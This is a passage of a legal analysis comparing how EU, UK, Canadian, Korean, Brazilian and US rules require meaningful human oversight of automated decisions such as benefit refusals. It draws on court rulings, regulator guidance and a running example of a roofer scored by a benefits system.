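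Laux and Ruschemeier respond to this problem by reading the Act more strictly. They argue that because paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective, the awareness rule must also be judged by its effect, and providers must take measures that make over-reliance less likely. They would extend this duty to deployers, as far as deployers control the causes of over-reliance, through the training and support that Article 26 requires. Their reading fits Article 14 as a whole, because a duty of effective oversight would mean little if a notice on the screen satisfied it. But it is still two scholars' interpretation, and a provider could answer that lawmakers could have explicitly required a reduction in bias if they had wanted one, and that "as appropriate and proportionate" points towards a lighter duty.

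A violation would be hard to prove even on the stricter reading. The roofer's wrongful refusal does not prove automation bias, because the caseworker may have studied his file and reached the wrong conclusion herself. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of many decisions.

Sometimes the correct output is unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from hiring in which the provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. A recruiter who accepts the list may have trusted the system too much, or she may have decided that a difference of one person is poor evidence of unfairness. EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold.

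Pushing harder against automation bias also has a drawback. A provider that fears a fine might design its screens to make overseers doubt every output. If a caseworker then overrides correct scores, the office and the applicants bear the consequences rather than the provider.

### What Spain's guideline adds

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 that describes a way to test whether overseers are paying attention. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it for testing and training. In AESIA's example, the system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice this, mark the output as wrong and enter the correct range.

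AESIA limits the mode to test environments, since a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. This is sensible, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because officials who know they are in a test will probably look more closely than they do in ordinary work.

Article 14 leaves open how people should be involved, but AESIA's guide generally recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend letting the system act first and reviewing the result later, because the harm to people's rights may be difficult to reverse. AESIA calls this later review "human on the loop", a narrower meaning than Baum and Laux give the term. The advice is sound for refusals of housing support if the office has enough staff. If it does not, requiring a person to validate everything may just lead staff to approve more decisions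 without reading them.

AESIA also recommends that the system record the action it proposed and the action the person took. An office could use these records to see that a caseworker has accepted 4,000 recommendations in a row, which would be a reason to review her workload or how she checks files. The system should also have a way to be shut down immediately, and the office should have a plan for working without it. Article 14 requires the stop function but not the plan, and a manager without a plan will be reluctant to stop the system.

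### Standards, guidelines and dates

Much of the detail that providers need will come from technical standards. Under the Act, if a provider follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 was originally meant to cover human oversight, and AESIA still listed it as "Logging, Transparency and Human Oversight" in December 2025. The draft that went out for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. The European standards bodies moved oversight to another part, prEN 18229-3, which the Serbian standards institute ISS (2026) listed as a new project in March. The German standards institute DIN published that part as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took public comments until 7 October.

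Judging by its table of contents, prEN 18229-3 is much more specific than Article 14. It has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, and on moving a system to a safe state. Other clauses cover reaction times, overloaded overseers, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and limits on the risk that remains when the deployer carries out the measures. For biometric identification, it has clauses on technically preventing unreviewed matches and on keeping reviewers independent of each other.

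The draft also contains one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Laux and Ruschemeier had called testing each oversight arrangement a possible gold standard, but doubted that standards bodies would want to require such costly testing for every high-risk system. The effect of the testing clause will depend on who has to test and whether the test involves real overseers under a normal workload.

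The Commission's guidelines are also unfinished. The draft of May 2026 covers only which AI systems count as high-risk, and Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives 23 June as the end of the consultation. The Commission appears not to have adopted a final version yet. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Those would be the natural place to explain how much a provider must do for oversight to be "appropriate and proportionate".

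Missing standards were one reason for the postponement in 2026. An updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, by October 2026. The rules for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

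Providers and deployers of systems already in service may have longer to comply. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Act covers older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date. The draft, which the Commission wrote before the amendment took effect, puts that date at 2 August 2026. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. If the benefits office installed its scoring system before the cut-off and the provider does not significantly change the design, the Act may not guarantee the caseworker a working override until August 2030.

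## When human involvement counts as meaningful in EU and UK data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018, so the roofer does not have to wait for the AI Act. It restricts solely automated decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing housing support does both, so Article 22 covers the decision against him unless the caseworker had a real part in it.

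Article 22 allows solely automated decisions of this kind only when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. A bank can try to rely on the contract exception, while a benefits office would normally need a law authorising its automated decisions.

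Article 22 refers to decisions "based solely on automated processing" and does not use the word "meaningful". That word comes from guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators revised in February 2018. Under those guidelines, a token review does not count, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Without an interpretation like this, any organisation could avoid Article 22 by having someone approve automated decisions without considering them.

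The law firm Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's borough councils, explains that human review has two separate roles in this area of law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the law can also require an organisation to provide it. In the benefits office, the caseworker's review has the first role if she studies the roofer's file before the letter goes out. If the system refused him without her and he then asks for a person to look at his case, a colleague's review has the second. That colleague can reverse the refusal, but the original decision was still solely automated.

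### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam appeal court

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal court, however, found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. The court treated the deactivations as solely automated, so Uber had to give the drivers information about the reasoning behind them. The court did not accept trade secrets as a sufficient ground for withholding that information.

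The Ola case concerned less dramatic outputs: a fraud probability score and an earnings profile for each driver, which affected the rides Ola's system offered them. The court held that these too fell under Article 22 and that Ola had to explain them. Although a single ride offer has little effect on a driver, a profile that shapes every offer can determine what he earns.

The Uber ruling matters to deployers mostly because the court expected Uber to provide evidence of what happened inside its risk team, which the drivers could not have known. The benefits office would be in the same position as Uber if it could produce the caseworker's signature but no account of what she looked at. But the rulings do not bind courts in other countries, and they do not settle how much review would have been enough.

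### When the score is itself the decision

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, it told her the score and outlined its method but would not disclose how it weighted the factors. SCHUFA argued that only the lender made a decision.

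The Court held that producing the score was itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan. The Court reasoned that the borrower would have little protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would owe her no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was produced.

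The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, though it is worded as a right. An organisation breaches it by taking the decision without a valid exception, whether or not the affected person objects. This helps people like the roofer, who may not know that a system scored them.

Suppose the software company ran the scoring on its own servers and sent the office only the number 22. If the office drew strongly on that number, the company would be making a solely automated decision about the roofer and would need its own exception. Having a caseworker make the final decision would not necessarily protect the company. The Court did not define "strongly", so a national court has to decide from the facts whether the office's reliance on the number meets that test.

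### What the affected person can have explained

A person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what this means, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her creditworthiness insufficient. (The small sum is a useful reminder that these disputes are rarely about large loans.)

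The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The roofer's explanation might then read: "With the same yearly income in twelve equal payments, you would have scored 55." This is much more useful to him than the list of factors that the Council of Europe's drafters thought might suffice in sensitive fields, because he learns what counted against him and can dispute it, though he still doesn't learn whether the system was right to count it.

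If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the affected person's.

The GDPR guarantees this information for solely automated decisions, so an office that gives the caseworker a meaningful role may have to explain less to the roofer under Article 15 than one that leaves her out. The AI Act's separate right to an explanation, once it applies, should narrow this difference for high-risk systems.

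### The Dutch fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for breaching Article 22. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A French human rights league submitted the complaints to the French authority, CNIL, and the Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

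The authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated the accounts of some drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the systems had flagged some of them for taking needless detours to raise the fare or for accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The authority also found a violation of the right to be informed, according to a passage of the decision that Stanciuc (2026) quotes in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

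Uber strongly disagrees. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it has never automated permanent deactivation. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the fraud suspensions and most of the period. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, which explains much of its size. According to the EDPB, Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

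The dispute over permanent deactivation is factual, and the appeal may resolve it. Uber could win on that point and still lose on the temporary suspensions. If the system locks a driver out on Monday and an employee reinstates them on Thursday, a human has reviewed the suspension, but only reversed it after the driver lost three days' fares. Uber's better argument is probably that a short enough suspension does not significantly affect drivers, though this will be hard to defend for those who live on what they earn that week.

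The fine offers less guidance on meaningful involvement than its size suggests. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Amsterdam appeal court had faced a harder case, in which employees did take part and the judges had to decide whether their involvement was real. A company that employs a few hurried reviewers can still argue that its situation differs from the one in the 2026 decision.

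### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

As of early December 2026, the EU has not amended Article 22. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of cases where automated decisions are permitted. It would also have let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it.

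Member states soon resisted the change. The first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, apparently dropped the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments agreed their common position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations with the European Parliament can start only when the Parliament has its own position. White's account of the main changes mentions none to Article 22. On 17 November, Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned.

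The proposal could return in the negotiations. For now, the 2018 wording and the Court's interpretation of it apply in full, including to companies whose AI Act duties have been postponed to December 2027.

### The UK moves from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

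Article 22A defines a solely automated decision, which the EU's text does not, as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B keeps restrictions for certain cases, mainly those involving sensitive data. Article 22C lists the safeguards for every significant automated decision. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22D, a government minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

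The old law allowed significant automated decisions in only three cases. The new one generally allows them if the safeguards are in place, according to Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, published while the law was still before Parliament. Computer Weekly later reported that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, had told a parliamentary committee that the Act had helped to "decimate" people's protections. That is a strong word for a law that keeps the right to human intervention, but Carlo has a point about who carries the burden. Under the EU rule the office needs an exception before it automates refusals, whereas under the UK rule it can often automate them and leave it to the people refused to complain.

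The main exception is sensitive data, which the law calls "special category" data and which includes information about health and ethnic origin. If the roofer's application mentions a back injury and the score is partly based on it, the office needs one of three things: his explicit consent, a contract that makes the decision necessary, or a law that requires or authorises the decision. For the last two, it must also meet a condition of substantial public interest. The other remaining restriction is that an organisation cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a set of purposes that the law approves in advance, as its legal basis for automated decisions.

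The change also alters what an organisation gains by claiming that a person was involved. In the EU a sham review may conceal an unlawful decision, while in the UK it may conceal one that would have been lawful with safeguards, which the affected person then loses. If the office openly describes its system as automated, a British roofer refused by that system can insist that a person look at his case. If the office says that the caseworker decided, he has no such right under Article 22C unless he can show that her part was not meaningful.

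EU rulings from after 2020 do not bind UK courts, though judges may take them into account. It is therefore uncertain whether a British court would follow the SCHUFA ruling and treat a credit agency's score as a decision. Lawyers on both sides could base arguments on the new wording, which refers to involvement "in the taking of the decision".

### The Information Commissioner's criteria

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) begins with three conditions: the system must make a decision about a person, the decision must be significant, and it must be solely automated.

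A system does not become the decision-maker by applying a simple rule that a person set in advance. The ICO's example is a shop that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. The benefits office probably could not rely on this argument, even though a manager chose the cut-off of 40, because the system first has to evaluate the roofer's circumstances to produce the figure of 22. The decision would also almost certainly count as significant, since the ICO gives refusal of housing support as an example of a legal effect.

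For involvement to be meaningful, the ICO says that a person should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

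The list is open-ended, and the ICO wants the reviewer to apply it to every decision about a person, so it rejects ad hoc spot checks. If the caseworker carefully reads one refusal in ten, that refusal may have meaningful human involvement, but the other nine do not. Sampling may still reveal faults that affect whole groups, but it doesn't change the legal status of the decisions nobody reviewed.

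The ICO is strictest about timing. A human must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the involvement must be synchronous, so reviewing refusals on Friday that were sent on Monday would not count. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person, and neither does typing in the data. The ICO gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically and looks at a case only if the customer challenges it, which makes the bank's decisions solely automated.

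The ICO's example of meaningful involvement gives surprisingly little detail. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The example omits how long the manager looked at the data, whether anyone asked the employee for a reason, and how often the manager decides against a warning. Lateness is also easy to check, whereas the ICO warns that profiling, which uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge fully. A benefit score is much closer to profiling than to a clocking-in record.

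The fifth criterion also has a gap. It directs the caseworker to the data "on which the decision was based", but the system may never have received relevant information, such as the roofer's signed contract for next month's work. A caseworker who checks only the system's inputs might meet the criterion and repeat the system's mistake.

The ICO asks organisations to record how the person was involved, evidence that Uber lacked in the Amsterdam case. *Human review*, a separate part of its audit toolkit, adds that reviewers need enough independence to challenge decisions. It says a review can fail to be meaningful because of automation bias or because people cannot interpret the output.

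This guidance is a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and the ICO appears not to have published a final version since. In April, the government was laying before Parliament the legal instrument that requires this code, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a minister's letter, *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). The code will be non-binding guidance. An office that follows the draft is in a reasonable position, but a court could read Article 22A differently, and a minister could change the test through regulations.

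### Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that British law does not adequately protect people from harm caused by AI. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 59 numbered findings in the committee's report, 20 of them formal recommendations to the government. Most concern a new AI Bill and a single independent regulator.

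The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants clearer law and stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions. According to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the "mere presence" of a person establishes neither meaningful involvement in a decision nor meaningful intervention afterwards. An office could therefore fail twice in the roofer's case, first if the caseworker signs without reading and again if a colleague confirms the refusal without reading.

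The ICO's draft already takes much the same view of token review as the committee does. The committee's proposal would go further mainly because Parliament would put the protection into law, where a minister or regulator could not weaken it as easily. The committee also wants organisations to tell people when they use AI with significant effects and to explain what they use it for. That would help applicants who do not know that a system was involved, which the ICO's criteria do not cover.

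The Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that companies that develop AI have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are in a worse position to prevent harm. The meaningful involvement test has the same weakness, because it examines the office and its caseworker, although a badly designed screen from the provider may be why the caseworker could not do better.

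The government had two months to respond. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed "with no commitments". The government may have replied without promising anything, or it may not have replied. Either way, the committee's proposals have not changed the law.

### The public law duty to inquire

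British public authorities also have a duty, older than data protection law, to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock described this duty in a 1970s case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to abandon a plan for comprehensive schools, and the Education Secretary ordered it to go ahead. The House of Lords, then the highest court, found the order unlawful.

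For the benefits office, the right question is whether the roofer qualifies for housing support, not whether he scored above 40. The caseworker may treat the score as evidence, as she might a colleague's note, but the office must take reasonable steps to find out what it needs to know. If the file shows twelve different monthly incomes and the instructions warn that the system handles irregular earnings badly, relying on the score of 22 without looking further would be hard to defend. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies the duty to the data behind an AI system, and warns that an authority may struggle to justify a decision if it cannot explain where key inputs came from or how good they are.

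The Tameside duty fills part of the gap that Articles 22A to 22D leave. It applies whether or not the decision is solely automated, so the office cannot avoid it by citing the caseworker's involvement. It also does not depend on the ICO's draft. But it does not cover the bank that scores loan applicants, because a private lender's ordinary decisions fall outside public law.

The duty to inquire is also limited. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that the authority decides how much to inquire, and that a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. An office that had tested its system on self-employed applicants and found few errors could probably rely on a low-risk score without checking every figure. Even if the roofer wins, the usual remedy is a fresh decision, which may be another refusal.

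Courts may be poorly suited to this kind of scrutiny in any case. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has announced a project on automated decisions in the public sector. Mondaq's *AI and public law* reports the Commission's view that judicial review may not work well for such decisions, and that it is still unclear whether an authority may lawfully use automation to carry out a particular statutory function. The roofer would have to pay a lawyer to argue a question that the Commission considers unsettled.

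### A caseworker who approves 98 per cent

Suppose a caseworker accepts 980 of the 1,000 recommendations they handle in a month. That 98 per cent approval rate looks like rubber-stamping.

The recommendations may have consisted of 900 approvals and 100 refusals. If she accepted every approval and overrode 20 of the refusals, she often disagreed with the system in the cases where an applicant has most to lose. If the system was wrong in exactly those 20 cases, she made no mistakes, and agreeing with it less often would have meant making some.

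But if the system was wrong 100 times, she let at least 80 errors through. In the worst case, all 20 of her overrides replaced correct outputs, and applicants would have done better without her. The approval rate is the same in each case, so it cannot show whether she improved the decisions.

The office needs evidence about how she worked, because the accuracy of the recommendations would not settle the legal question either. If she approved 980 correct recommendations without opening a file, her involvement would still not be meaningful under the ICO's criteria.

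| What the ICO's draft asks about | Evidence of a real review | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | She opens the file before the letter goes out | The system sends letters overnight and she signs the next morning |
| Influence | The payment follows her decision | The payment software uses only the score |
| Authority | She can depart from a score herself | Each override needs her manager's consent |
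| Training | She knows that irregular income lowers scores | She believes that 22 means a 22 per cent chance of qualifying |
| Relevant data | She reads the income figures | Her screen shows only the score |

Some of this evidence matters more than the rest. If her decisions have no effect on the payment software, her training and diligence make no difference to the outcome. The time she spends on each file is more ambiguous. Nine seconds is too short to read a roofer's accounts, but it may be enough to confirm that an applicant left out a required form. The office would have to compare her times with what each kind of file requires.

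The approval rate can still be a reason to investigate. In SCHUFA, the near-automatic link between a poor score and a refusal was part of the background to the Court's ruling, and a British or EU regulator could reasonably start with the 98 per cent. But agreeing with a score is different from drawing strongly on it. If the caseworker assessed a sample of files before seeing the scores and her decisions matched them in 97 per cent of cases, most of her agreement would not come from relying on the system. If they matched in only 80 per cent, the scores would probably be changing some of her decisions, and someone should find out whether those changes are improvements.

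The ICO's test also applies to each decision separately. A reviewer may have studied 600 files carefully and approved another 400 unread, and her monthly approval rate would not show which group a particular person's file was in. A colleague's approval rate of 70 per cent would not show that his review was meaningful either, since he might be overriding scores to stay within a budget without reading the files.

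## How other national frameworks build the duty

Under EU and UK data protection law, much depends on whether a person took a real part in a decision. Other governments have designed the duty of oversight differently. Canada scores each system its departments use, and the score determines the caseworker's role. South Korea puts duties on the businesses that supply high-impact AI. Colorado gives a refused applicant a human review. Many governments have only instructed their own departments or published advice. These differences largely determine whether somebody reads the roofer's file before the refusal takes effect or only after he has complained.

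### Impact levels in Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has bound federal departments since 2019. The Government of Canada amended it on 24 June 2025 after a fourth review, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The directive is an internal government rule, not a statute.

The directive covers systems that make an administrative decision about someone or help an officer make one. A system that shows an officer a score or recommendation is covered even if the officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives benefit applications as an example. Similarly, a caseworker's signature doesn't take a system off the EU's high-risk list. Software that only checks whether an applicant filled in every mandatory field is outside the directive's scope.

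Before using a system, a Canadian government department must answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the score into a percentage and assigns one of four levels. Up to 50 per cent (Levels I and II), the system may decide without direct human involvement. From 51 per cent (Levels III and IV), the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision.

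That was the wording in the 2023 version, and it has the same weakness as UNESCO's "final human determination", since a person can satisfy it by signing a decision without reading it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 revision, is stricter. At Levels III and IV, people must review the system's decisions or recommendations for "accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. At the lower levels, people take part in quality assurance and can override decisions.

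The risk score determines whether a person must make the final decision. Suppose the benefits office's system gets 95 of the 169 points, or 56 per cent. Level III then applies, and the caseworker must make the final decision. But a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points on another 41 questions, about safeguards, may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The deduction lowers the 95 points to about 81, or 48 per cent, which puts the system at Level II and allows it to refuse the roofer by itself.

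The discount is defensible because it gives departments a reason to build safeguards early. But some of the points are for consultation, privacy and data quality, none of which would have a person check the roofer's income figures. It would make more sense to let good safeguards lower the score without removing the human decision.

The weighting is also odd, because the questions about the decision and its impact are worth at most 60 points together, or 36 per cent of the total. Those answers alone cannot bring a system to Level III, however serious the effect on the applicant. The remaining points needed have to come from the data, the algorithm and other features of the project. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so an office that knows little about its supplier's algorithm may get a lower risk rating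 than one that has investigated. Publication, which starts at Level I, and expert review, which starts at Level II, should catch some of these problems.

As for understanding, the 2023 version required no training at Level I and recurring courses only at Level IV. The draft extended training to every level, with technical content at Levels III and IV. From Level II up, it also required a department that refuses a benefit to tell the applicant the principal factors behind the output and how officers used it. The roofer could learn that his monthly variation lowered the score and, if the office was candid, that the caseworker simply followed the score.

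The draft also required departments to record overrides and use them to find faults. For example, if caseworkers overrode 40 refusals of self-employed people in a month, the department would have to investigate the system rather than leave caseworkers to keep correcting its decisions.

Under the 2023 version, a breach could lead to measures under Canada's Financial Administration Act, but the draft removed that section. The directive sets no fines, and an applicant would normally have to challenge the refusal itself through whatever appeal the benefit scheme offers. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, provinces, cities or banks. A bill that would have regulated AI in private companies died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

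### Duties on operators in South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The relevant duties apply to high-impact AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and are used in certain areas. CSET's English translation of the act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes public services among those areas.

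Operators of such systems must provide a meaningful explanation of the results, including the main criteria behind them and a summary of the training data. They must also have a plan for protecting users, set up a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, and keep records of what they did, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). They need only make efforts to assess the impact on fundamental rights.

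Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists the supervision duties of operators. They must define when and how people can intervene, install ways to interrupt the system and roll back its actions, train staff to know its limits and when to escalate a problem, and name a responsible manager. These rules are more specific than Canada's about stopping a system and reversing its effects, but less specific about individual decisions, because the operator chooses when people intervene and could choose a point after a refusal has been sent.

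It's also unclear whether the benefits office would be an operator. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a newsletter on the Act and the content industry, explains that an operator either develops AI or uses another company's AI to provide a product or service. Someone who only uses AI output to make their own content is a user. The office provides a public service, which suggests it is an operator, but applicants never use the scoring system, which suggests it is a user. If the office is only a user, the software company carries the operator's duties. The company can supply an override button but cannot give the caseworker the time or permission to press it. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by giving deployers their own duties.

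Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on the Act's limits in social security, describes the Act as a mixture of the European emphasis on rights and the American emphasis on industry, leaning toward the American. Yang notes that Korean data protection law separately gives people rights over AI decisions about them. Those rights would be of little use to the roofer, because they cover only fully automated decisions and exclude the automatic decisions that public authorities make under Korea's general administrative law.

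The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. An operator could easily save more than the maximum fine by employing one fewer reviewer. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, written about the draft decree, calls the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic". That seems about right as a description of the pressure on companies that don't want to comply, but it goes a little far because companies that do want to comply now have a fairly concrete list of things to build.

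Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would combine duties on operators with rights for affected people. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*, which compares principles from many countries, lists human participation and the ability to contest decisions among the bill's principles. The Senate approved a revised text in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. That text would let people affected by a high-risk system ask for an explanation, contest the result and obtain human review. It would also allow fines of up to 50 million reais or 2 per cent of turnover.

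The Senate's text also contains an unusual exception. Operators need not provide human oversight of a high-risk system if they can show that oversight is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, though they must then adopt effective alternatives. This is more honest than requiring a review that everyone knows will be a formality, but it also gives operators a reason to understaff. An office with three caseworkers and 10,000 applications could argue that reading each file would be disproportionate, when the real problem is that it has too few caseworkers.

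### Rights to a human decision in California, Colorado and China

California's privacy agency issued rules on automated decision-making technology that took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when a business uses the technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which means using the output to make a decision without human involvement.

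Under the definition of human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A bank whose loan officer meets all three requirements doesn't have to comply with the rules on automated decisions for those loans. If she knows how to read a credit score but isn't allowed to depart from it, the rules apply.

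Customers then have a right to opt out of the technology, but a business can avoid offering the opt-out by providing an appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). For the bank, an appeal will usually be cheaper, since only customers who have been refused and have the energy to object will use it. California's rules therefore let the business decide whether customers can prevent an automated refusal or only try to have it reversed afterwards.

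The rules apply to businesses, so they could cover a landlord who screens tenants with AI but not the public office that refuses the roofer. Each violation can lead to a civil penalty.

Colorado has replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI systems. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, and the attorney general must complete the implementing rules before it takes effect. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) presents the change as a sign that opposition from industry and the Trump administration has influenced at least some states.

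The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. This trigger is broader than California's because the Act still applies when a caseworker reviews the output diligently. The Act covers eligibility for public benefits, but it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which fits a private contractor better than a public office. The attorney general or a court may therefore have to decide whether the benefits office is a deployer.

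A person who gets an adverse decision can request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in conducting the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its important limits, the kinds of data that went in and the principal factors behind it

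This is probably the best short definition of review in any of these laws. It also fills the gap in the ICO's fifth criterion, because primary evidence could include the roofer's signed contract even if the system never received it. The rule against defaulting to the output goes further than the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. But a breach would be difficult to prove, because the paperwork could look the same whether a reviewer who confirmed the refusal defaulted to the 22 or agreed with it after reading the file.

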